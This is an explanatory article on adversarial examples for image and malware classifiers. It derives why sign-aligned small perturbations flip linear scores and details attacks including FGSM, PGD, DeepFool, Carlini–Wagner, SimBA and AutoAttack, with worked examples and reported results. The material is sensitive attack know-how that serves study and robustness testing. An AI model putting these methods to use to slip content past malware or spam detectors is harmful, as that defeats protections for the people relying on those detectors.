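# Adversarial examples from small, aligned perturbations: how they are built and why they work

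## What an adversarial example is and how tiny changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered by a small, deliberately chosen amount so that a classifier mislabels it, although its true class stays the same. The usual illustrations are photographs. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, shows a picture of a pig with an added pattern too faint for the eye to notice. A neural network labels the altered picture an airliner. Classifiers of text, sound, network traffic and computer files have the same weakness. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes these cases as "evasion attacks", in which the attacker changes only the inputs to the finished model and does not interfere with its training.

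The classifiers that adversarial examples fool still label new images accurately, and they cope with random noise much stronger than the change that defeats them. Much of the explanation is that a change too small to matter in any single input value can have a large effect when many thousands of values change together, each in the direction that moves the classifier's score the same way. For the simplest kind of classifier, a weighted sum of the input values, a few lines of algebra give the exact effect.

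### Classifiers, boundaries and budgets

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of n numbers, where n is called the input dimension. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so n is 150,528. Here each value lies between 0 and 1. The classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for every class, and its label is the class with the highest logit. Converting the logits into probabilities keeps their order, so it doesn't change the label.

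A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. An input's margin is its distance to the nearest boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness at an image as this distance, since it equals the size of the smallest change that alters the label.

Three norms are commonly used to measure the size of a perturbation δ, the list of n changes that the attacker adds to the input. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The same perturbation can have very different sizes under each. If an attacker shifts all 150,528 values by 1/255, the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, the perturbation measures 0.004 in ℓ∞, 1.5 in ℓ2 and 590 in ℓ1. If the attacker instead changes only one value, from 0 to 1,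 all three norms equal 1. The budget ε is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use, so it must be stated with a norm.

The three norms are only stand-ins for what a person notices. Mądry and colleagues stress that the right set of permitted changes depends on the problem; small rotations of an image are another reasonable choice. For the ℓ∞ norm, at least, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a principled argument based on precision. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so if the classes are well separated, a sensible classifier should give the same answer when every value changes by less than that.

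The loss measures how wrong the classifier is on a labelled input. It is low when the correct class gets a high probability and rises as that probability falls. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the classifier's weights while the data stay fixed. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The search uses the input gradient, which lists the n rates at which the loss (or a score) changes as each input value changes. Brightening a pixel raises the loss if its entry is positive, and darkening it raises the loss if the entry is negative. In an aligned perturbation, every component takes its sign from the input gradient, so all of them push the score the same way. Computing this perturbation directly requires the classifier's weights, and NIST classes an attack with that access as white-box.

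An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack has to produce one particular label. When there are many classes, an untargeted attacker can aim for the nearest rival class, so an untargeted attack never needs a larger perturbation than a targeted one. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) instead call these "generic" and "specific" errors, and reserve "targeted" for attacks on a particular user or set of samples.

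### Where the idea came from

Biggio and Roli date the first adversarial examples to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Lowd and Meek, fooled linear spam filters by changing a few words in an email while keeping it readable. Spammers were already doing something similar by hand, misspelling words typical of spam and adding words typical of honest mail. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013 and posted online later, introduced a general method that follows the gradient of the classifier's score downhill until the label changes. They used it on handwritten digits and malicious PDF files, against support vector machines (a standard family of classifiers, linear in its simplest form) and small neural networks. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), this was the first demonstration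 that optimisation could defeat learning algorithms in this way. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect in deep networks for image recognition and gave adversarial examples their name. Their attack was targeted, meaning that it looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that would produce a chosen label. In one set of pictures, a well-known network, AlexNet, labelled every altered image an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 such images was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps of an 8-bit image. For every network and image they tried, they found a barely distinguishable image that the network got wrong.

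### The best perturbation of a linear score

Take a classifier with two classes, A and B, and a single score, w·x + b. Here w is a list of n weights, one for each input value, b is a constant, and w·x means: multiply each input value by its weight and add up the products. A positive score gives class A, a negative one class B. (With two logits, the score is the difference between them.) Now add a perturbation:

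w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ

The perturbation changes the score by w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. This change doesn't depend on the original input, so the same perturbation moves the score by the same amount for every input. To raise the score, the attacker makes w·δ as large as the budget permits. To lower it, the attacker makes w·δ as negative as the budget permits. The two cases differ only in the sign of δ, so it is enough to solve the first.

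Under an ℓ∞ budget, each component δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε, independently of the others. The product wᵢδᵢ is largest, at ε|wᵢ|, when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. Choosing every component this way gives δ = ε sign(w), where sign(w) lists the sign of each weight as +1 or −1. The total gain is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or ε‖w‖₁. The size of a weight does not affect the perturbation, so even a value with a tiny weight changes by the full ε. This does not increase the ℓ∞ norm, which is the size of the largest change.

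An ℓ2 budget requires the squares of δ's components to sum to no more than ε², so a larger change to one component leaves less of the budget for the others. The gain w·δ equals the length of w times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when δ points along w. The best choice is therefore δ = εw/‖w‖₂, which changes each component in proportion to its weight and gives a gain of ε‖w‖₂.

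An ℓ1 budget limits the total change an attacker can make across all values. Changing value i by one unit shifts the score by the absolute value of wᵢ, so the attacker does best to put the whole budget into the value with the largest absolute weight. This shifts the score by ε‖w‖∞, the budget times that absolute weight. An example is the PDF experiment of Biggio and colleagues, whose classifiers counted how often certain keywords occur in a file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Against the linear support vector machine, the attack amounted to repeatedly adding the most heavily weighted keyword until its count reached the permitted maximum, then moving on to the next. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost any malicious file past the detector. Pixel values also have a maximum, 1, so an ℓ1 attacker on images would have to saturate one value after another.

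The score has size S = |w·x + b|. The label flips when the gain reaches S, so setting the gain equal to S and solving for ε gives the margin.

| Norm of the budget | Perturbation that raises the score most | Gain | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε sign(w) | ε‖w‖₁ | S / ‖w‖₁ |
| ℓ2 | εw / ‖w‖₂ | ε‖w‖₂ | S / ‖w‖₂ |
| ℓ1 | ε on the largest weight, with that weight's sign | ε‖w‖∞ | S / ‖w‖∞ |

In each row, the norm that limits the perturbation is paired with a norm of the weights. The general rule is Hölder's inequality, by which w·δ is at most the p-norm of δ times the q-norm of w, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. In *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks*, from a course at Purdue University, Chan (2020) uses the inequality to prove that no ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than S/‖w‖₁ can reach the boundary, then checks that a multiple of sign(w) of exactly that size does reach it. This lecture looks for the smallest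 perturbation that reaches the boundary, while the next (Chan, 2020) maximises the loss within a fixed perturbation budget. For a linear score, the two problems have the same answer up to a scaling factor.

A changed input is an adversarial example only if its true class stays the same, which nothing so far guarantees. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) derive a condition for this when the true class is also determined by a linear rule, with its own weights. The attacker moves the input straight towards the classifier's boundary and just past it. If the two sets of weights point in directions an angle θ apart, the input gets closer to the true boundary by cos θ times the distance it travels. Its true class stays the same as long as it started further from the true boundary than that. If both rules point in exactly the same direction and share a boundary, crossing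 the classifier's boundary also changes the true class, so no adversarial example exists. The attack gets easier as the angle widens. A linear classifier is therefore vulnerable to the extent that it puts weight on features that do not decide the true class.

### Why aligned changes add up and random ones cancel

In the ℓ∞ case, suppose n = 150,528, ε = 1/255, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one input value by ε then contributes only 0.01/255, or about 0.00004, to the shift. But the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, so all 150,528 contributions have the same sign and add up to about 5.9.

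A change of 5.9 is large for a score. Suppose the score is a difference of logits and the classifier gives class A a probability of 95%, which corresponds to a score of 2.9. Subtracting 5.9 lowers the score to −3.0, which gives class A a probability of 5% and class B 95%, even though no value in the image has changed by more than the smallest step the file format can record.

If the attacker instead tosses a coin for each value to decide whether to add or subtract 1/255, the perturbation is just as large as before in all three norms. Each contribution still has size 0.00004, but its sign is random, so the typical total is only about 0.015. This changes the 95% probability of class A by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

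Squaring the total shows why the gap arises. If each of the n contributions has size a, the square consists of n squared terms, each equal to a², and n(n − 1) cross terms, each the product of two different contributions. With random signs, a cross term is as likely to be −a² as +a², so the cross terms contribute nothing on average. That leaves na², so the typical total is a√n. With aligned signs, every cross term is +a², so the square is n²a² and the total is na. The aligned total is therefore √n times the typical random one, or about 388 times for n = 150,528. Similarly, 150,528 coin tosses typically leave one side ahead by only a few hundred, because most of the tosses cancel. A random perturbation of all 150,528 values thus typically has about the same effect as 388 aligned changes.

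A random perturbation is very unlikely to move the score as far as an aligned one. Only about one in 3.5 million pushes the score down by five times the typical amount, and even that is a shift of just 0.08. Making the random changes larger does not help much either, because each value would typically have to change by about 1.5 to move the score by 5.9, and values only run from 0 to 1. An attacker with imperfect knowledge does much better. If 60% of the signs are right and 40% are wrong, the correct signs cancel the wrong ones and leave a net fifth of the values pushing the score down. This shifts the score by 1.2, nearly 80 times the typical random shift.

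The example makes all the weights equal, which slightly overstates the typical advantage of aligned over random signs. For an ℓ∞ budget, that advantage is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which reaches √n only when all the weights have the same magnitude. In this example, it would be about 310 if the weights followed a bell curve, and 1 if only one weight were nonzero, since there would be nothing to add up. For an ℓ2 budget, the advantage doesn't depend on how the weights are distributed. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that, for linear classifiers, the random noise needed to cause an error is larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor of √n, up to a constant. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers an attacker who can choose the worst perturbation only from combinations of m random directions, and finds that the factor becomes √(n/m). In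 the image example, an attacker limited to 1,505 random directions, 1% of the total, would need only about ten times the budget that an unrestricted attacker would need.

Szegedy and colleagues measured the same contrast on real images, the handwritten digits in the standard MNIST collection. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so n is 784 and √n is 28. Perturbations averaging 0.062 per pixel reduced one linear classifier's accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused errors on only 5% of the images. A small neural network with two hidden layers behaved similarly. Perturbations averaging 0.058 made it misclassify every image, while random noise of 0.1 caused no errors and random noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5%. At a noise level of 1, the digits were hardly readable, but half of them were still classified correctly.

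The sum of 5.9 assumes that the weights still have a size of 0.01 when there are 150,528 of them. Whether trained classifiers keep their weights that large as n grows is an empirical question that can't be settled by algebra.

### Handwritten 3s and 7s

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tried the ℓ∞ perturbation on a classifier for which the algebra above holds without approximation. They trained logistic regression, a linear score followed by a function that squeezes it into a probability, to tell the 3s of MNIST from the 7s. Write y = +1 for one digit and y = −1 for the other. The loss on an image is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). Its input gradient is the weight vector w multiplied by −y and by the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong digit. Since that probability is always positive, the signs of the gradient are the signs of w, reversed when y = +1. Every 3 therefore gets the same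 perturbation, and every 7 gets its negative. After the attack the loss is

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

and no other change within the budget can make it higher.

The classifier's error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% at ε = 0.25. Because the attack is exact, an image changes label if and only if ε exceeds its ℓ∞ margin, so nearly all of these digits lay within 0.25 of the boundary.

A change of 0.25 per pixel is visible. It is about 64 times the 1/255 of the earlier example, and it has to be large because there are only 784 values, so far fewer contributions add up. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this budget by arguing that an MNIST pixel in effect records only ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. The true class is therefore unchanged, as the definition requires. Printed as an image, the perturbation's pattern, sign(w), is a speckle in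 which a person would not recognise anything related to 3s or 7s. Biggio and colleagues had found something similar when they made a linear support vector machine classify a 3 as a 7 under an ℓ1 budget. They capped the summed change at about 20, roughly a tenth of the total change from shifting all 784 pixels by 0.25, and the images classified as a 7 only weakly resembled one.

If aligned changes cause the errors, a classifier has to be trained on them to withstand them. Adversarial training does this by training a network on inputs perturbed to fool it in its current state. Goodfellow and colleagues compared it with training on plain noise, using a deeper network on the full set of ten digits. After ordinary training, the network mislabelled 89.4% of images carrying a sign-aligned perturbation of 0.25. Adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%. Training with a fixed amount randomly added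 to or subtracted from each pixel reduced it only to 86.2%, because such noise has, on average, no effect on a weighted sum and so gives the network almost nothing to correct.

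## How the perturbation is built in a deep network

A deep network computes its logits in many layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and passes them through a nonlinear function. An attacker therefore cannot read the best perturbation off a single list of weights, but can compute the input gradient at any point. Backpropagation, which training uses to work out how the loss depends on the weights, also gives the rate of change of the loss with respect to every input value. One forward pass and one backward pass yield the whole gradient, whether the input has 784 values or 150,528. Attacks differ mainly in how many of these gradients they compute and in what they optimise.

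### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Close to an input x, the loss L behaves almost like a linear function:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

Here g is the input gradient at x. The attacker can't change L(x), so the task is to make g·δ as large as possible, which is the linear problem solved earlier with g in place of w. Under an ℓ∞ budget the solution is δ = ε sign(g), and the altered input is

x′ = x + ε sign(g)

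Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this attack in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). If the linear approximation held over the full step, the loss would rise by ε‖g‖₁. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired label and subtracts the step to lower that loss.

A single step was enough to make classifiers of the time mislabel most test images. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a shallow softmax classifier, which computes one linear score per digit and turns the scores into probabilities, mislabelled 99.9% of the test images with an average confidence of 79.3%. The deeper network with the 89.4% error rate reported above was a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. It was more confident in its errors, at 97.6% on average. A convolutional maxout network mislabelled 87.15% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs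 in ten classes, at ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixel values.

FGSM fails when the gradient at x is a poor guide to the loss further away. A function of two inputs is enough to show how. Suppose an attacker changes the two values by δ₁ and δ₂, and the correct class then leads its nearest rival by

s = 1 − 4δ₁ + δ₂ − 20δ₁δ₂

The label changes once the lead s is negative. At the starting point the gradient of s is (−4, 1), so FGSM raises the first value and lowers the second. With ε = 0.2, the linear approximation gives a lead of 1 − 0.8 − 0.2 = 0. The actual lead is 0.8 because the product term adds 0.8, so the label stays the same. Raising both values by 0.2 is within the same budget and does change the label, since it gives a lead of −0.4.

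Something similar happens in large networks. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio ran FGSM against the Inception v3 network on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which are photographs in 1,000 classes. At the smallest ε they tried, 2/255, the attack halved the network's accuracy. Raising ε to 32/255 reduced accuracy hardly any further. Accuracy fell almost to zero at 128/255, but by then people can't recognise the pictures either. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets FGSM could not fool the network on every image, even with a very large ε.

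### Many small steps

The obvious remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again at the new point, and repeat. Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method. It starts at x₀ = x and applies the update

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α sign(g(xₜ)))

where α is the step size and g(xₜ) is the gradient at the current point. The clip operation returns any value that has moved more than ε from its original to the edge of the budget, and keeps every value within the valid range for a pixel. Applied to the two-input function with ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the method finds the perturbation that FGSM missed:

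| Step | Gradient of s before the step | (δ₁, δ₂) after the step | Lead s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−4, 1) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 |
| 2 | (−2, −1) | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (−4, −3) | (0.2, 0.1) | −0.1 |

The first step moves in the same direction as FGSM. At the new point, the second entry of the gradient has changed sign, so the second step moves δ₂ back up. The third step would take δ₁ to 0.3, so clipping returns it to 0.2. The perturbation is still a sum of small changes that each lowered the lead when the attacker made them, but the attacker takes their signs from the gradient at each point along the path.

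In their experiments, Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by 1/255 per step. With the budget ε measured in units of 1/255, they took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps. For a budget of 16, this gave 20 steps, four more than a value needed to reach the edge of the budget if it always moved in the same direction. The iterative method fooled Inception v3 more often than FGSM did for budgets below 48/255, and with less visible damage to the picture.

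Kurakin and colleagues also built a targeted version, because ImageNet has many similar classes and an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. The targeted version steps towards the class that the network considers least likely for the image. It made the network misclassify most images even at small budgets. But when they printed the altered images and photographed the prints, these finer perturbations survived worst and FGSM's survived best, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

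The best-known iterative attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), as described in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). It uses the same update as the basic iterative method and treats the clip as a projection, which is a move to the nearest point the budget allows. For an ℓ∞ budget, projecting means clipping each value separately. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε whenever it gets longer, and usually steps along the gradient instead of its sign.

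The main addition is a random start. The attacker moves x to a random point within the budget, runs the steps from there, and can repeat the run from other random points. The attack succeeds on an image if any run fools the network. Restarts help because a deep network's loss has many local maxima, points where any small step lowers the loss, and a single run stops at whichever one it reaches.

The step size α has to suit the number of steps. If α times the number of steps is less than ε, a run that starts at the image can't reach the edge of the budget. If α is 2ε or more, every step moves each value with a nonzero gradient to one of its two limits, so the attack can't make small corrections. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 for a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, and 7 steps of 2/255 for a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. A common step size now is a quarter of the budget. Durgule (2026), in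 *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used it with 20 steps and three restarts on small pictures of clothing, and found that the loss levelled off before the last step.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's outcome depends on its starting point by running it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, even though the perturbations were typically at nearly right angles to each other. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

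Stronger attacks still lowered accuracy measurably. An MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened by adversarial training kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM, 93.2% under a single 40-step run of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. A hardened CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps. Testing only with FGSM would have overstated the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

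In a deep network nobody knows the best perturbation, so it is hard to tell how close PGD comes to it. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made the comparison in small linear networks, for which they could derive the best ℓ2 perturbation. They ran PGD with 50 steps and five restarts. The cosine of the angle between its perturbations and the derived ones averaged between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Random perturbations gave a cosine of about 0. PGD therefore found nearly the best direction in these networks, although linear networks are an easy case.

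Successive gradients can disagree, and the attack then wastes steps going back and forth. Momentum attacks, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2017, keep a running total m of the gradients and step according to its sign:

mₜ₊₁ = μmₜ + g(xₜ)/‖g(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α sign(mₜ₊₁))

Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm prevents a few steep points from dominating the total. The constant μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. If μ = 1, they don't fade, and m has the same signs as the average of all the scaled gradients so far. Suppose one pixel's entries in four successive scaled gradients are 3, −1, 2 and −1, in some small unit. Plain steps would move the pixel up, down, up and down, back to where it began. With momentum and μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2, 4 and 3, so the pixel rises at every step.

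A momentum step takes the same amount of computation as a PGD step. Momentum can accumulate for too long, so that old gradients outweigh newer and better ones. The benchmark *BlackboxBench* (2023) found this when it tested perturbations computed on one network against another. Momentum attacks became less effective with more rounds.

### The shortest way across the boundary

FGSM, PGD and their momentum variants are fixed-budget attacks, in the terms of *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025). The attacker sets ε and raises the loss as far as possible within it. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and so estimates the input's margin. A fixed-budget attack can also find this perturbation approximately if the attacker repeats it with different budgets to narrow down the smallest one that works. *AttackBench* (2024) does this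 in ten search steps. The methods below search for the smallest perturbation directly.

Szegedy and colleagues stated the problem in 2013: minimise ‖δ‖₂, subject to the network giving x + δ a chosen label t and every value staying between 0 and 1. An optimiser can't easily handle the condition on the label, because the label stays the same until it suddenly switches. They therefore replaced the condition with the loss for label t and minimised

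c‖δ‖₂ + L(x + δ, t)

The constant c sets how heavily the optimiser penalises a large perturbation. If c is too high, the optimiser stays near the original image and the label doesn't change. If c is too low, the perturbation is larger than necessary. The attacker therefore solves the problem for a series of values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that produces label t. For each value, the attacker uses box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and keeps each variable within upper and lower limits.

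This procedure would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, or bowl-shaped, but a deep network's loss isn't, so the result is an approximation. The procedure is also slow. In timings by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, computing one perturbation took more than 4 seconds for an MNIST network and more than 50 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network.

DeepFool, their own method, avoids the search over c. It treats the network as linear around the current point, moves to where the linear approximation puts the boundary, and then makes a new approximation there. With two classes and a score f whose sign decides the label, each step is

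r = −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the score at the current point. This is the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that brings a linear score to zero. The algorithm repeats the step until the label changes and adds up all the steps. Because the steps tend to converge on the boundary without crossing it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the sum by 1.02.

Take the score f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ − 0.25 and the input (1, 0.5), where f = 0.25. The boundary is the curve x₁x₂ = 0.25. The gradient of f is (x₂, x₁).

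- The first gradient is (0.5, 1), with squared length 1.25. The step is −(0.25/1.25) × (0.5, 1) = (−0.1, −0.2), which leads to (0.9, 0.3). A linear score would now be zero, but f is 0.02.
- At the new point the gradient is (0.3, 0.9), with squared length 0.9. The step is −(0.02/0.9) × (0.3, 0.9) = (−0.0067, −0.02), which leads to (0.8933, 0.28), where f is 0.00013.
- The third step is only (−0.00004, −0.00014). It reduces f to less than a hundred-millionth, though f is still positive.

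DeepFool's three steps add up to (−0.1067, −0.2201), a perturbation of length 0.2446. Multiplying it by 1.02 gives a length of 0.2495 and brings f to −0.0045, so the label changes. The shortest route to the boundary ends at about (0.933, 0.268) and has length 0.2415. DeepFool's perturbation was about 1% longer than this before scaling and 3% longer after, because the first step follows the gradient at the starting point, and on a curved boundary the later steps correct the distance without fully correcting the direction.

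With more than two classes, DeepFool first chooses which boundary to approach. For each rival class, it divides the gap between the current class's logit and the rival's by the length of the gradient of that gap. This estimates the distance to the boundary with that rival, and the algorithm steps towards the nearest boundary. The nearest boundary may not be with the class that has the second-highest logit. Suppose one rival trails by 2 and its gap has a gradient of length 10, while another trails by 1 with a gradient of length 2. The first rival's boundary is closer, at an estimated distance of 0.2 compared with 0.5. Every rival requires its own gradient, so each step takes a lot of computation when there are 1,000 classes. The version in the software library CleverHans, described in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), therefore lets the user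 limit the number of classes to consider. This version works only as an untargeted attack.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. Its ℓ2 perturbations were slightly smaller than those from L-BFGS and much smaller than FGSM's. For the ImageNet network CaffeNet, the average perturbation was 0.27% of the length of the image, compared with 3.5% for FGSM. Part of this gap arises because FGSM is designed for ℓ∞ and used a single ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, whereas DeepFool adapts the size to each image. When they adapted DeepFool to ℓ∞ and measured in that norm, its perturbations were still about two to three times smaller than FGSM's on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

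The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), returns to the approach of Szegedy and colleagues but replaces the loss. For a target label t it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·h(x + δ), where h = max(largest other logit − logit of t, −κ)

With κ = 0, h is positive while any other class scores higher than the target class, and zero otherwise. Once h is zero, the search only tries to shrink the perturbation, which moves the image back towards the original, so it settles close to the decision boundary. An attacker who wants a confident mistake can use a larger κ, which makes the search continue until the target class scores κ higher than every other class.

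Carlini and Wagner chose this objective after testing seven candidates. The worst was the usual cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the target class's probability, which produced perturbations about three times as large as the best candidate did. They traced the poor results of some probability-based objectives to the balance between the two terms. At a clean image, the target's probability is close to zero and barely responds to small changes, so c has to be very large for the search to make progress. In one of their measurements, the gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough for the start is hundreds of thousands of times too large at the boundary, so the size of the perturbation has almost no influence on the search there. A logit changes almost linearly between the clean image and the adversarial example,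 so a single c can work throughout.

Using probabilities can also make the computed gradient zero. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, greatly increases the logits. If the correct class's logit exceeds the others by a little over 100, the other classes' probabilities are too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The computed gradient is then zero, so FGSM has no gradient sign to use. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, scaled the logits down before computing probabilities and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack made the network assign the chosen label to 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

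The Carlini–Wagner search also keeps every pixel value in range by optimising a new variable v, where x + δ = ½(tanh(v) + 1). The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, lies between −1 and 1, so the result is always a valid image and needs no clipping. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient is zero for all the others, and the search alternates between two pixels, each having the largest change in turn. The ℓ∞ version therefore penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes are below it.

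Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, but it found much smaller perturbations. Their average ℓ2 length was 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on ImageNet, compared with 0.85 and 0.91 for DeepFool. In their comparison of objectives, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each, although 1,000 steps usually came close to the final answer. With the ℓ∞ version, they could give an ImageNet picture any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. In the same tests, single-step FGSM reached a random target label on ImageNet 2% of the time, even with the best ε for each image, while the iterative version succeeded 99% of the time.

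### Building a perturbation without the gradient

An attacker who can't see the weights can't run backpropagation, but may be able to submit images and read off the probabilities. This is enough to estimate the gradient. Raising one pixel value slightly and noting how the probability changes gives one entry, so a full gradient for 150,528 values takes that many queries, plus one for the original image. SimBA, short for Simple Black-box Attack, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2019, skips the estimate and goes straight to the perturbation:

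1. Pick a direction at random from a fixed set, without repeating any. In the simplest version, each direction is a single pixel value.
2. Add a step of size ε in that direction. If the probability of the correct class falls, keep the change.
3. If it does not fall, try subtracting the step, and keep that change if it helps. Otherwise leave the direction alone.
4. Continue until the label changes or the queries run out.

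The final perturbation is therefore the sum of the accepted changes, each of which lowered the probability of the correct class. With a linear score and two classes, one of the two signs lowers that probability for every value with a nonzero weight, so the accepted changes all move the score in the same direction, as in an aligned perturbation. If SimBA tried every value, it would add ε times the right sign to each, which is the same perturbation that FGSM gets from one gradient.

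SimBA can stop much earlier if ε is larger. In the earlier example, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and a starting score of 2.9, changing one value by 0.2 shifts the score by 0.002. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, SimBA reaches the boundary after about 1,450 accepted changes. These take roughly 2,200 queries, since the first sign tried is right half the time. After T accepted changes, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of ε√T, which is about 7.6 here. A white-box attacker who spread the change over all 150,528 values would need a length of only 0.75. SimBA's perturbation is about ten times as long because it changes few values to save queries.

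Instead of single pixels, the directions can be wave-like patterns that each cover the whole image. Guo and colleagues found that the broadest, or low-frequency, patterns fooled ImageNet networks with fewer queries. The formula for the perturbation's length stays the same because the patterns are at right angles to each other, as single pixels are.

SimBA can get stuck because it accepts one change at a time. In the two-input example used for FGSM, with ε = 0.2, suppose it tries the first value first. Raising it cuts the lead from 1 to 0.2, and raising the second value then brings the lead to −0.4, so the attack succeeds. If SimBA tries the second value first, it lowers that value, which cuts the lead only from 1 to 0.8, and keeps the change. Changing the first value in either direction then has no effect, and the attack fails because SimBA never returns to a direction it has already used.

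Attackers can query the target network less by computing gradients on a substitute network of their own. In *BlackboxBench*, attacks that combined queries with a substitute network were among the most efficient, with high success rates even for very small perturbations. These attacks depend on the fact that perturbations that fool one network tend to fool others.

### The attacks that now serve as the standard

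To measure robust accuracy, a tester attacks every test image and counts those that the network still classifies correctly. A weak attack can fail on images that a stronger one would get misclassified, so the result is an upper limit on the network's true robustness. Testers usually use AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), researchers have tested it on more than 50 models, and it supplies the scores for RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks.

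AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that a tester can't weaken the test by tuning it badly. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them:

- The opening attack is Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss and no target. When progress stalls, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.
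- A targeted Auto-PGD follows, with a loss called the difference of logits ratio. This loss divides one difference between logits by another, so multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves it unchanged and the scaling effect of defensive distillation can't hide the gradient.
- FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, is a minimum-norm attack. Like DeepFool, it repeatedly approximates the boundary as linear and steps to it, but it also pulls each step back towards the original image.
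- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, much as SimBA does, which makes it useful against networks whose gradients are uninformative.

The attacks run one after another, and an image counts as robust only if it withstands all four. More robust networks therefore take more computation to test, because an image that succumbs to one attack skips the rest. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) counted forward and backward passes for the ℓ∞ version. The attacks used an average of 192 passes per image on a CIFAR-10 network that lost all its accuracy, and 6,691 on one of the two most robust networks, which kept 67.8% accuracy at ε = 8/255.

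An attack's strength depends on its software implementation as well as its algorithm. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations on nine networks, scoring each by how close it came to the best result any of them found over the whole range of budgets. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one code library and 26% in another. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A tester using the weaker version would have judged the same networks to be far more robust.

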